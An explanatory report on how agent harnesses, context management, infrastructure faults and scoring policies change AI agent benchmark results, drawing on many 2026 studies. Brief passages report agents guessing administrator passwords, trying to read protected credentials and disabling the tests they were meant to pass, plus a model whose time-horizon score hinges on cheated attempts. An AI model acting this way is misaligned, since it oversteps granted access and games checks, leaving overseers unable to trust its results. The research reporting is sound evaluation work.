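Agents that look alike on other measures can differ in how long they take. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 closely monitored tasks. Both fully completed 26% of the tasks, but OpenClaw took about three times as long, so a tight deadline could have lowered its score below NanoBot's. Speed alone can be a poor guide, though. NanoBot did at least as well as OpenClaw with fewer resources on 18 tasks, but both systems failed on 10 of those.

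Cost figures can also be wrong, because some harnesses include cached text in their count of input tokens and others report it separately. Arjmandi's software applied one convention to all three harnesses, which overstated the cost of one of them by roughly five to eight times wherever usable records existed. The first version of the paper based its cost conclusions on those figures. Arjmandi recalculated the figures from the raw records for a revision in September 2026.

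## Control loops and context management

A token budget limits how long an agent can work. The harness controls when the model plans, when it acts and how much of its earlier work it can still see, so two agents with the same model, tools and budget can behave quite differently.

### The main loops

Most loops are variations on ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. In the basic cycle, the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out, and the tool result goes back to the model.

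Triframe, one of METR's harnesses, adds a round of deliberation before every action. An advisor, a separate call to the model, suggests a strategy. Several actors then propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated action, then starts again. It can therefore reject a bad command before running it, but each action requires many model calls.

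In a planner-then-executor harness, the model plans only once, without using any tools. The harness then puts the plan into a fresh prompt, and the model carries it out with tools. Because the model can't look anything up while planning, it may base the plan on a wrong guess.

METR describes Codex as a simple loop much like ReAct, with a better file-editing tool and far longer instructions. Claude Code's main loop is also simple, but the model can start subagents with their own context to search code or plan the next steps. Both products prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. These phases blend together, and the loop does not enforce them the way Triframe enforces its rating stage.

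According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, for example to report that it has fixed failing tests. This works when a user can reply, but evaluations usually have no user. METR found that GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs with a short report offering further work, such as committing the changes, even though no user was there to accept.

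### What the model gets to remember

When Claude Code compacts a long conversation, it keeps the most recent exchanges and summarizes the rest. Anthropic warns that early instructions may be lost and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. After compaction, a model may see the original task, a summary and the last few steps, as in the prompt template in *RECAP* (2026). That template attributes the summary to "another agent", although the summary covers work on the same attempt.

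Codex's summary is harder to inspect. According to Bolin, it includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. An outside evaluator can see that compaction happened but cannot read the item.

Other harnesses trim the history without summarizing it. Some keep tool results only from the last few turns. The most drastic method, called discard-all, clears the whole history of tool calls, so the model starts again from little more than the question. Subagents help keep the main agent's context short, because each one works in its own context and returns only its final response. However, the main agent doesn't receive the pages a subagent read, so it can't catch what the subagent overlooked.

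Harnesses also differ in whether they keep the model's earlier reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's models, describes a rule that keeps the reasoning while tool results arrive and drops it when the user sends a new message. But some harnesses, including one called Terminus, deliver tool results as user messages, so the model would lose its reasoning at every step. DeepSeek therefore ran the model in Terminus with reasoning off, and it scored 39.3% on TerminalBench 2.0. In Claude Code, it scored 46.4% with reasoning on and 37.1% with reasoning off, slightly less than in Terminus. Claude Code's 7-point advantage apparently came from a message format that let the model keep its reasoning, not from a better loop.

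### Search scores with and without context management

Context management can have a large effect on search scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and more than 20% of its BrowseComp attempts exceeded it. Without context management, the model scored 51.4%. DeepSeek had the harness reduce the context whenever it was 80% full. Summarizing the history raised the score to 60.2%, and the discard-all strategy raised it to 67.6%.

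The choice to use context management affects comparisons with other models. DeepSeek's results table lists GPT-5 at 54.9%, with no indication that context management was used. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 3.5 points below GPT-5 without context management and almost 13 points above it with context management.

Deleting the history works better than summarizing it because, according to *AgentSwing* (2026), each reset gives the agent a new attempt at the question and models answer more precisely when their context is smaller. Each attempt is less likely to reach an answer, but the agent gets more of them, so part of the gain from discard-all comes from trying again.

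Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) combines the two methods. The harness summarizes the history when it reaches 80,000 tokens and clears everything when the agent runs out of turns. As the computing budget grew, the model's BrowseComp score rose from 55.8% to 73.1%. Meituan had also prepared the model for this harness by training it on 15,000 examples of summarizing, which improved accuracy by about 3%.

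Later results show gains of a similar size. Discard-all added 10.6 points on BrowseComp for the medical search agent in *QuarkMedSearch* (2026). In *CORE* (November 2026), context management raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 70.8% to 80.1% with the same search tool. A better search method had added 8.2 points in the same system, so managing the context helped about as much as improving the search.

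*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods. The table shows results for four of them, along with plain ReAct, on 100 BrowseComp questions. Each result is an average of five runs with a limit of 100 turns.

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 35.0% | 33.8% | 1.2 points |
| Summarize at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 49.0% | −2.4 points |
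| Discard-all | 44.6% | 46.0% | −1.4 points |
| Keep the last three turns' results | 43.8% | 42.0% | 1.8 points |
| Subagents | 54.0% | 44.0% | 10.0 points |

Qwen and GLM look about equal in four of the rows, but Qwen is 10 points ahead with subagents. Xia and colleagues suggest that subagents suit models with stronger agentic ability, since the main agent has to decide when to delegate. They judged that ability by the models' ReAct scores, and Qwen's average over three benchmarks was less than 3 points higher than GLM's. Another model showed a similar trend, but these are still few models to base a rule on.

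These methods addressed early stopping as well as memory limits. In plain ReAct, 53% of Qwen's attempts ended with the model giving up or offering a wrong answer that it had called uncertain, usually long before its context window was full. Such endings became more common as failed searches piled up in the context, and telling the model to keep searching made almost no difference. With summaries, they fell to 2% of attempts. Another 38% ended with no answer, mostly because the agent had run out of turns, so a higher turn limit might have raised the score further.

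The four methods in the table used about 1.7 to 2.7 times as many tool calls as plain ReAct. Xia and colleagues also tried a simpler way to use extra calls, running plain ReAct eight times on each question and taking the most common answer. Qwen then scored 52.7%, close to its result with subagents, and 62.3% when they ignored attempts in which it had given up or expressed doubt. The comparison with subagents is not equal, because eight attempts take far more tool calls than one attempt with subagents. But the results show that Qwen could often find answers it missed in a single run, and that its 35% score was a poor measure of what it could do.

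### What summaries lose

A summary can lose information even when the overall score goes up. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the successful run had left.

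The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46.0% with summaries by the weakest summarizer to 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5. The range was wider on the search tasks, from 31.6% to 62.0%, even though Claude Opus 4.8 did the searching every time. In an ordinary agent, the model usually summarizes its own work, so a model that reasons well but summarizes poorly may look weak on long tasks.

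The loss from compaction depended on where the agent kept its progress. On search tasks, average success fell from 52.9% when compaction came early to 34.6% when it came late, because more of the evidence existed only in the conversation. On coding tasks, average success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because finished work stayed in the project's files. When the coding agent resumed late in a task with its half-finished files but no history or summary, it solved 71.9% of these tasks. It solved 15.6% when it started from the untouched project with the same number of actions left.

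Missing information often led the agent to repeat work until it ran out of actions. Distorted information could make it stop too soon, for example when the summary presented a tentative finding as settled.

The test was harsher than ordinary compaction. The coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, far below the length at which a real harness would compact the history, and the exact action limit left no spare actions. Some attempts would probably have failed even with the full history. The action limit also helps explain why compaction hurt here but helped on BrowseComp, where compaction let the agents search for longer.

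### One model in three loops

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared control loops directly. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace preregistered predictions, then ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with three attempts per question.

One harness used ReAct, and another used a planner-then-executor loop. In the third, Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. Starace first called this harness "triframe-style", but in METR's triframe harness the raters compare possible actions before any of them runs.

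The table shows accuracy on the 86 Level 2 questions, the harder group. A software defect ended some of the Claude models' attempts. The main figures count those attempts as wrong, and the figures in parentheses leave them out.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
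| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace predicted a gap of at least 10 points between the best and worst loops for at least one model on Level 1, and Haiku's gap was 23 points. The prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the loop failed. With the defective attempts excluded, the Level 1 gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest.

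Two narrower predictions also did poorly. Planner-Actor-Rater was expected to beat ReAct on Level 2 but not Level 1. It had a clear advantage on Level 2 only with the Claude models. Planning first was expected to help most on questions with attached documents, but Starace found no reliable advantage on the 16 such questions.

Opus's headline gap of 28 points between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater excludes the defective attempts. Counting them as wrong halves the gap to 14. Of the 348 attempts that never finished, 314 failed because Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error after compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the context. Those attempts had probably run long enough to need compaction, and long attempts tend to involve hard questions, so excluding them may inflate the scores of the two planning harnesses. Counting them all as wrong is too harsh, because some would have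 succeeded. The real gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Half of the 30 combinations of model, loop and level were incomplete, and all the incomplete ones used Claude models. Starace also turned reasoning mode off for every model, and a model that can think at length before acting may gain less from a separate planner. Most seriously, the ReAct harness had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per Level 2 attempt, compared with 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor, and part of that difference may come from browsing page by page.

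The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the loop better. Opus's Level 2 scores differ by only 1 to 4 points, depending on how the defective attempts count, and Sonnet's by 2 to 4. The difference is 4 points for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 20 to 26 for Haiku. Among the Claude models, this looks much more like the prediction that Starace rejected, with a large effect on the weakest model and a small one on the other two. Gemini is a strong model, but its 11-point difference does not fit this pattern.

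Measuring the gap between the best and worst of three loops also exaggerates small effects. The best score can't be lower than the worst, so chance alone will produce a gap. Starace reports that the interval around GPT-5.5's 6-point gap on Level 2 narrowly excludes zero, but every pairwise comparison of that model's loops is compatible with no difference.

### Why METR found no clear difference

METR found much smaller differences when it compared its own harnesses with the commercial products. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

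To make a bootstrap sample, a researcher draws at random from the original results, so some appear several times and others not at all. Repeating this many times shows how much a conclusion depends on the particular tasks and runs in the test. We would expect a figure like 50.7% from two equally good harnesses. The 14.5% leans toward Triframe, but by the usual standard a significant win for Triframe requires a figure below 2.5%, and a significant win for Codex requires one above 97.5%.

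Neither percentage shows how large the difference is. A harness with a tiny advantage can win nearly every sample if the measurements are precise, and one with a large advantage can win only 70% if they are noisy. METR's result is therefore consistent with both equal harnesses and a moderate difference that the test was too imprecise to detect. METR concludes that the products don't make "a huge difference", which the evidence supports better than a claim that they make none.

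METR also compared each product with the METR harness that seemed to suit its model. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR corrected some scoring faults and, as a further check, gave Opus in Claude Code a larger token budget, but the products still had problems in this setting. In one run, Opus followed a four-step plan in Claude Code and identified its solution as poor at the last step, but still submitted it.

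The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. METR tested whether a commercial product beats a general harness that already works well, mainly on software tasks, where much of an agent's progress is saved in files. Starace's 28-point gap is between the best and worst of three harnesses on questions that often require browsing, and the worst harness had different tools. Between harnesses with the same tools, the gaps for Opus and GPT-5.5 were small enough that a test like METR's could easily miss them. METR also tested only two models, both strong, so its result does not contradict the large effect on Haiku. Gemini's 11-point gap is harder to explain because the tools were the same and the defect did not affect it, and Starace does not identify a cause.

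## Tool failures, faulty connections and machine resources

The software defect in Starace's GAIA study was one of many faults that can keep a good attempt from counting. An agent can find a correct solution and still score zero because the connection to the model drops, a program is missing, the machine runs out of memory or the grader can't read the answer. Such faults have more chances to occur when an agent has a code interpreter, web search and a large token budget, because it uses more tools and runs longer.

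### Replies that never arrive or stop halfway

Most harnesses reach the model through an API, an interface that lets software send a prompt to the company running the model. If the company's servers are overloaded, the reply may come late or not at all. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, reports 768 scored runs from eight agents and another 215 runs that ended in API failures after the harness had used up its retries.

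A missing program can disable a tool without stopping the attempt, as happened to OpenCode's search tools in Liu and Han's offline tests. In their tests on 445 bug fixes, Qwen3.8-27B's replies were often cut off at the output limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue after a cut-off reply, and 52 of its attempts had such replies. OpenCode doesn't, and 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off reply, of which 33 failed. With this model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent.

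Truncation seems to account for only part of the deficit. The 33 failures make up 7.4% of the tasks, which is nearly the size of the whole deficit, but some of those attempts would have failed anyway. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which OpenCode had ended on a cut-off reply and ran each one twice with the original limit and twice with a larger one. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.076). The 13 extra passes come to six or seven tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the full set. This estimate is rough, since a new run could hit the limit on other tasks too.

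Claude Sonnet 5 has had similar trouble on Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and its replies sometimes exceeded the length limit. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens, which they say might have helped.

### Connecting a harness to a benchmark

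SWE-bench's grader can't use a bug fix, even a correct one, unless it is submitted as a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. It ignores anything the agent says about its work. Programming harnesses often produce patches by default, but OpenClaw, a harness for general assistants, does not, so it needs a software adapter to connect it to the benchmark.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two adapters for OpenClaw, using the model GLM 5.1 and the same 350 bugs in eight programming languages. The minimal adapter put the agent in the right workspace, passed on the bug description and asked the model to write a patch in its final reply. Such a patch is easy to get wrong because it must give exact line numbers and reproduce the surrounding code, and even a missing final line break can make it unusable. With the full adapter, the agent edited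 the project's files directly. The benchmark's software then compared them with the originals to produce the patch, leaving out stray files that the harness had created.

OpenClaw fixed 67 bugs (19.1%) with the minimal adapter and 257 (73.4%) with the full one. The grader could not apply 69.1% of the patches from the minimal adapter, compared with less than 1.5% from the full one. Of the roughly 108 minimal-adapter patches it could apply, 67 (62%) fixed the bug. So most of the 54-point difference came from the format of the patches rather than from finding the fix.

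The remaining 11 points between 62% and 73% are harder to explain. The full adapter also changed the prompt and how the workspace was prepared, and Zheng and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't isolate any one of these changes. The usable patches may also have been for easier bugs. Each adapter had only one run, but chance is very unlikely to have produced a difference this large, which is about twice the widest gap the study found between harnesses that all had full adapters.

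Taking the solution from the files also lets an agent get credit for a fix it finished before its harness crashed. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek's own harness on 45 hard bugs, it ended with an error in six attempts. In three of those, the agent had already produced a working fix, which still counted.

### Memory and processing power

Agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a share of a machine's memory and processors. Anthropic began an investigation when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

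The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard used a service that allowed short spikes above that amount.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01), and the share of attempts with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

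Tripling the recommended resources, an intermediate setting, cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1% without clearly changing the success rate. Most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway, so preventing crashes doesn't explain the extra successes. Liu and Han saw something similar in mini-SWE-agent, where most of the context window overflows caused by long histories came on tasks that the other harnesses failed too.

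Errors fell by another 1.6 points between triple resources and no cap, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from an error had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise would remain unexplained. Anthropic's explanation is that generous resources let agents use more resource-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages and running memory-intensive tests.

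One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing a standard collection of data science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. A comparison between two such models could come out differently on a machine with more memory.

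The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with 10 attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. That seems reasonable for coding tests like these, though the right threshold will depend on how much memory the tasks need.

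Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a large surplus, then chose settings that wouldn't affect the scores. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach. Most of the remaining errors are model refusals and replies that exceed the length limit.

### Grading faults

In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scoring code disqualified some correct answers because they contained spaces or newlines. METR found the fault by reading transcripts from tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harnesses, and then corrected the scores.

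This kind of check can reveal faults that hurt the commercial products, but it would probably miss any that hurt only METR's harnesses, because nobody was looking for tasks where those harnesses had done unexpectedly badly. To be fair to both, an evaluator would have to inspect the surprising failures of each.

Faults can also produce passes that an agent didn't earn. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests harnesses built by models. One test checks that a harness won't reveal a file outside its permitted folder, but a harness with a broken file-reading tool would also keep the file secret. *Doc2Harness* therefore adds positive controls, which check that a pass reflects the required behavior. If a control fails, the test counts as failed.

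Zheng and colleagues found a more consequential fault, which Kirgis and colleagues also describe. The version history in some of their workspaces exposed later versions of the code. After Zheng and colleagues removed these versions, Claude Opus 4.7's score on the 300 affected tasks fell from 84.7% to 76.7%, while GPT-5.5's changed by about a point or less. None of the nine models scored higher after the cleanup. Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, but the fault could clearly favor one model over another.

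A grading fault usually takes less work to fix than a fault in the agent's workspace. Evaluators can regrade saved answers, as METR did, but they must rerun an agent that had too little memory or saw the official fix. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now reflect this difference. If the first number changes, evaluators must rerun the agents. If the second changes, they only need to regrade old attempts, and if the third changes, old results still stand.

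### Is recovering from a fault part of capability?

It seems reasonable to expect an agent that meets a broken tool to try again, find a way around it or ask for help, as we expect a programmer to. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Stop* by introducing faults into 102 bug-fixing tasks. Some faults were temporary, such as a workspace that failed twice and then recovered. Others were lasting barriers that the agent had no authorized way to remove, such as a source folder it couldn't edit.

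The researchers defined what an agent must observe before it can reasonably conclude that it needs help. If a software package is missing, for instance, the agent must have seen an error message and also tried and failed to install the package. Eight models had up to 80 steps per task. When a barrier was lasting, the models gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of seven or eight steps. They then made about 39 more tool calls on average, and a third of the runs used up all 80 steps. The agents could have stopped at any time by submitting their work and marking it as unverified.

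Some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one such unsafe request in 18% of its runs with lasting barriers. Every detected unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

In the same harness, the two GPT-5.6 models never ran out of steps on these tasks, whereas Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often did. Chen and colleagues then made a small change to the harness, adding a tool for asking a human for help and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7% overall, and by 73 percentage points for Kimi. Recovery from errors therefore depends on both the model and the harness, although Zhang and colleagues had attributed it to the harness.

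The new tool also caused a few agents to give up too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help without writing any code, although the workspace would have recovered if the agent had kept trying. Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

An ordinary pass rate would show little of this, because an agent that can't edit the faulty code can't properly fix the bug. An agent that reports the problem after eight steps gets the same zero as one that guesses passwords for 80. Asking for help improves the score only if someone answers. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had a script remove the barrier once an agent had asked for help, and had the harness remind Qwen3-Coder-30B of the evidence it had collected. With the reminders, the model asked for help more often, and its success rate on blocked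 tasks rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its success rate on tasks without faults stayed at about 50%.

Whether a score should include recovery from faults depends on what the test is meant to measure. It clearly should if the test measures how agents cope with real working conditions. If the test is meant to measure bug fixing, a lasting barrier provides no information about that ability. Temporary faults are harder to judge, because the agent can choose to retry. But the comparison is fair only if every agent faces the same faults, as Chen and colleagues arranged. In most benchmarks, faults occur at random, so one agent may face worse ones than another.

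### What to do with faulty runs

Evaluators can restart a run spoiled by a fault, leave it out or count it as a failure. *Async-RBench* (2026) restarts runs with documented infrastructure faults. *Group of Skills* (2026) leaves such runs out of its averages, as Liu and Han do. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) keeps errors in the total, including failed installations.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A passes 60, fails 36 and loses 4 to faults. Agent B passes 57, fails 28 and loses 15 to faults. If the evaluator restarts the lost runs, A passes 2 of its 4 and B passes 3 of its 15.

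| Policy | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60.0% | 57.0% | A by 3.0 points |
| Leave out | 62.5% | 67.1% | B by 4.6 points |
| Restart | 62.0% | 60.0% | A by 2.0 points |

The reason is easier to see in general terms. If an agent passes $k$ of $n$ tasks, loses $f$ to faults and would pass a share $r$ of those on a restart, its scores are

$$S_{\text{count}} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad S_{\text{leave out}} = \frac{k}{n-f}, \qquad S_{\text{restart}} = \frac{k + rf}{n}.$$

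Restarting the runs lost to faults gives the same score as counting them as failures only if every restarted run fails, and the same score as leaving them out only if the agent passes the lost tasks at the same rate as the others. In the example, B passed 67% of the unaffected tasks but 20% of the restarted ones. The attempts lost in Starace's study may also have been on harder questions.

Restarting a run usually gives the best estimate, but it can be abused to inflate scores. An agent that succeeds half the time would score 75% if the evaluator gave it a second attempt after every failure. Async-RBench therefore never restarts a run because of a low score and never picks the best of several valid attempts. Accelerate Bench had 65 more valid runs than it needed and kept the three most recent for each task, regardless of score.

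Under all three policies, evaluators must also decide what counts as a fault. When a container ran out of memory, Anthropic treated it as an infrastructure error, but Accelerate Bench counts it as the agent's failure. Both choices are defensible, since the agent chose a method that needed too much memory and the evaluator set the limit.

*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer infrastructure, retries a run if something goes wrong before the agent starts work and scores whatever happens afterwards. If it also retried later failures, an agent could get another attempt by breaking its own network connection. But under this rule, an agent may lose points for a problem it didn't cause.

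Even a careful rule for excluding faulty runs can raise scores. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) used simulated users to answer agents' questions, and an audit found that 11% of the simulated users' decisions were wrong. The study excluded a run if a mistake could have changed the result on a criterion the agent failed, but not if a mistake might have helped the agent pass, so undeserved passes could remain in the scores.

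How a study handles runs lost to faults matters little when faults are rare. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scored 2,062 of the 2,073 runs in its additional experiments, so the 11 missing runs could change the overall pass rate by only about half a percentage point. The choice matters far more in an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which filtered out about 27% of attempts because of infrastructure errors. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining attempts, its pass rate over all attempts could be from 44% to 71%, depending on how many of the excluded ones would have passed.

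How disputed runs are scored can have an even larger effect on a time horizon. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model had cheated as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

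## Swapping the whole harness while the model stays fixed

Most comparisons so far changed one part of the harness, such as the search engine or the token budget. A harness swap changes everything around the model at once: the prompt, tools, control loop, context management and error handling. Studies of such swaps seem to contradict each other. In some, the choice of harness changes the score nearly as much as the choice of model, and in others it makes almost no difference.

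Liu and Han cite two of the largest effects, a spread of 23.8 percentage points across six harnesses and one of 27.4 points across five harnesses with the same model. The second comes from an early version of Claw-SWE-Bench, in which swapping models changed the score by only slightly more, 29.4 points. Epoch AI has reported gaps of up to 15 points between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also shows large gaps between harnesses running the same model. It includes CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. CORE-Bench's maintainers declared it solved after a change of harness, but they had also corrected grading errors, so the new harness accounts for only part of the improvement.

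Other studies found smaller effects from changing the harness. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits a group of guests. Across 53,100 attempts, the harnesses' average scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Liu and Han report a spread of 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, compared with 16.8 points across 12 models with the harness fixed. Arjmandi found no clear average advantage for the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models.

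### Reruns as a yardstick

A score gap between two harnesses means little unless we know how much the score varies between identical runs. Liu and Han therefore reran the same configurations and compared the score changes from swapping harnesses with those from rerunning.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The main tasks were bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They separated the 45 hardest, which annotators had estimated would take an hour or more to fix, from 447 others. The agents worked offline so that they couldn't download published fixes. The table shows how many of the 45 hard bugs each configuration fixed in each run.

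| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37 and 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 and 27 | 21 and 20 | 24 and 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21 and 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 and 18 | 20 and 18 | 22 and 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 14 (of 44) | 17 and 18 | 19 (of 43) and 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 11 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 10 |

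Each harness scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied with the remaining one. The harnesses' average scores across all seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

Liu and Han then counted flips, tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. At the median, a rerun and a harness swap each flipped 13% of the hard tasks, while a model swap flipped 26%. The choice of harness also had little effect on which files the agent edited. The similarity between the sets of files edited in two attempts at a task was 0.80 after a rerun, 0.79 after a harness swap and 0.74 after a model swap, where 1 means the sets are identical.

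Equal flip rates don't prove that two harnesses are equally good. If a swap flipped 13% of the tasks and every flip favored the same harness, the scores would differ by 13 points. Liu and Han checked for this pattern by seeing whether a harness that alone solved a task in the first run did so again in the second. In the 12 cases where two harnesses disagreed in both runs, the same harness won both times in 5 and the winner changed in the other 7. Chance would produce about the same split, but a modest advantage could easily go undetected in only 12 cases.

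The larger set of bugs puts firmer limits on how much the harnesses could differ. Four models ran on it, giving 12 comparisons between pairs of harnesses. In eight, the whole 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero, so a larger difference is unlikely. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though Claude Code sends the model far more text at every step. The other four comparisons all involved OpenCode and a Qwen model. They include the deficit of 8 to 9 points that seems to come partly from replies cut off at the output limit.

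The widest gap was with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. OpenCode fixed 27 of the hard bugs in each run, while mini-SWE-agent fixed 21 and 20, a difference of 14 points with a 90% interval of 7 to 23. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model. OpenCode may help this model only on hard bugs, or the 14 points may be an overestimate, because the largest of many gaps is usually partly due to luck.

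Liu and Han found that swapping the harness had little effect in other settings too. DeepSeek's own harness fixed 21 of the hard bugs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, within the range of the three general harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, the 90% intervals ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness. With the model fixed, the releases brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use.

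### How much spread chance can produce

The flip rate shows how large a gap to expect between two equally good harnesses. Suppose they attempt the same $n$ tasks and a share $f$ of the outcomes flip. Each flip moves the difference in scores by $1/n$, with an equal chance of favoring either harness. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}.$$

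With a flip rate of 13%, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445. Chance differences of up to about twice the standard error are common, so a 10-point gap on 45 tasks is weak evidence that one harness is better. Liu and Han calculate that a test on their 45 hard bugs would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 bugs, the test would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

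Many studies report the gap between the best and worst of several harnesses, which exaggerates chance differences further. If five harnesses are equally good, the expected gap is about 2.3 times the standard deviation of one score. The standard error above is for a difference between two runs, so dividing it by $\sqrt{2}$ gives this standard deviation. On 45 tasks it is 3.8 points, so the expected gap is nearly 9 points.

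| Tasks | Standard error of a difference | Expected spread, 3 equal harnesses | 5 equal harnesses | 7 equal harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 350 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 445 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

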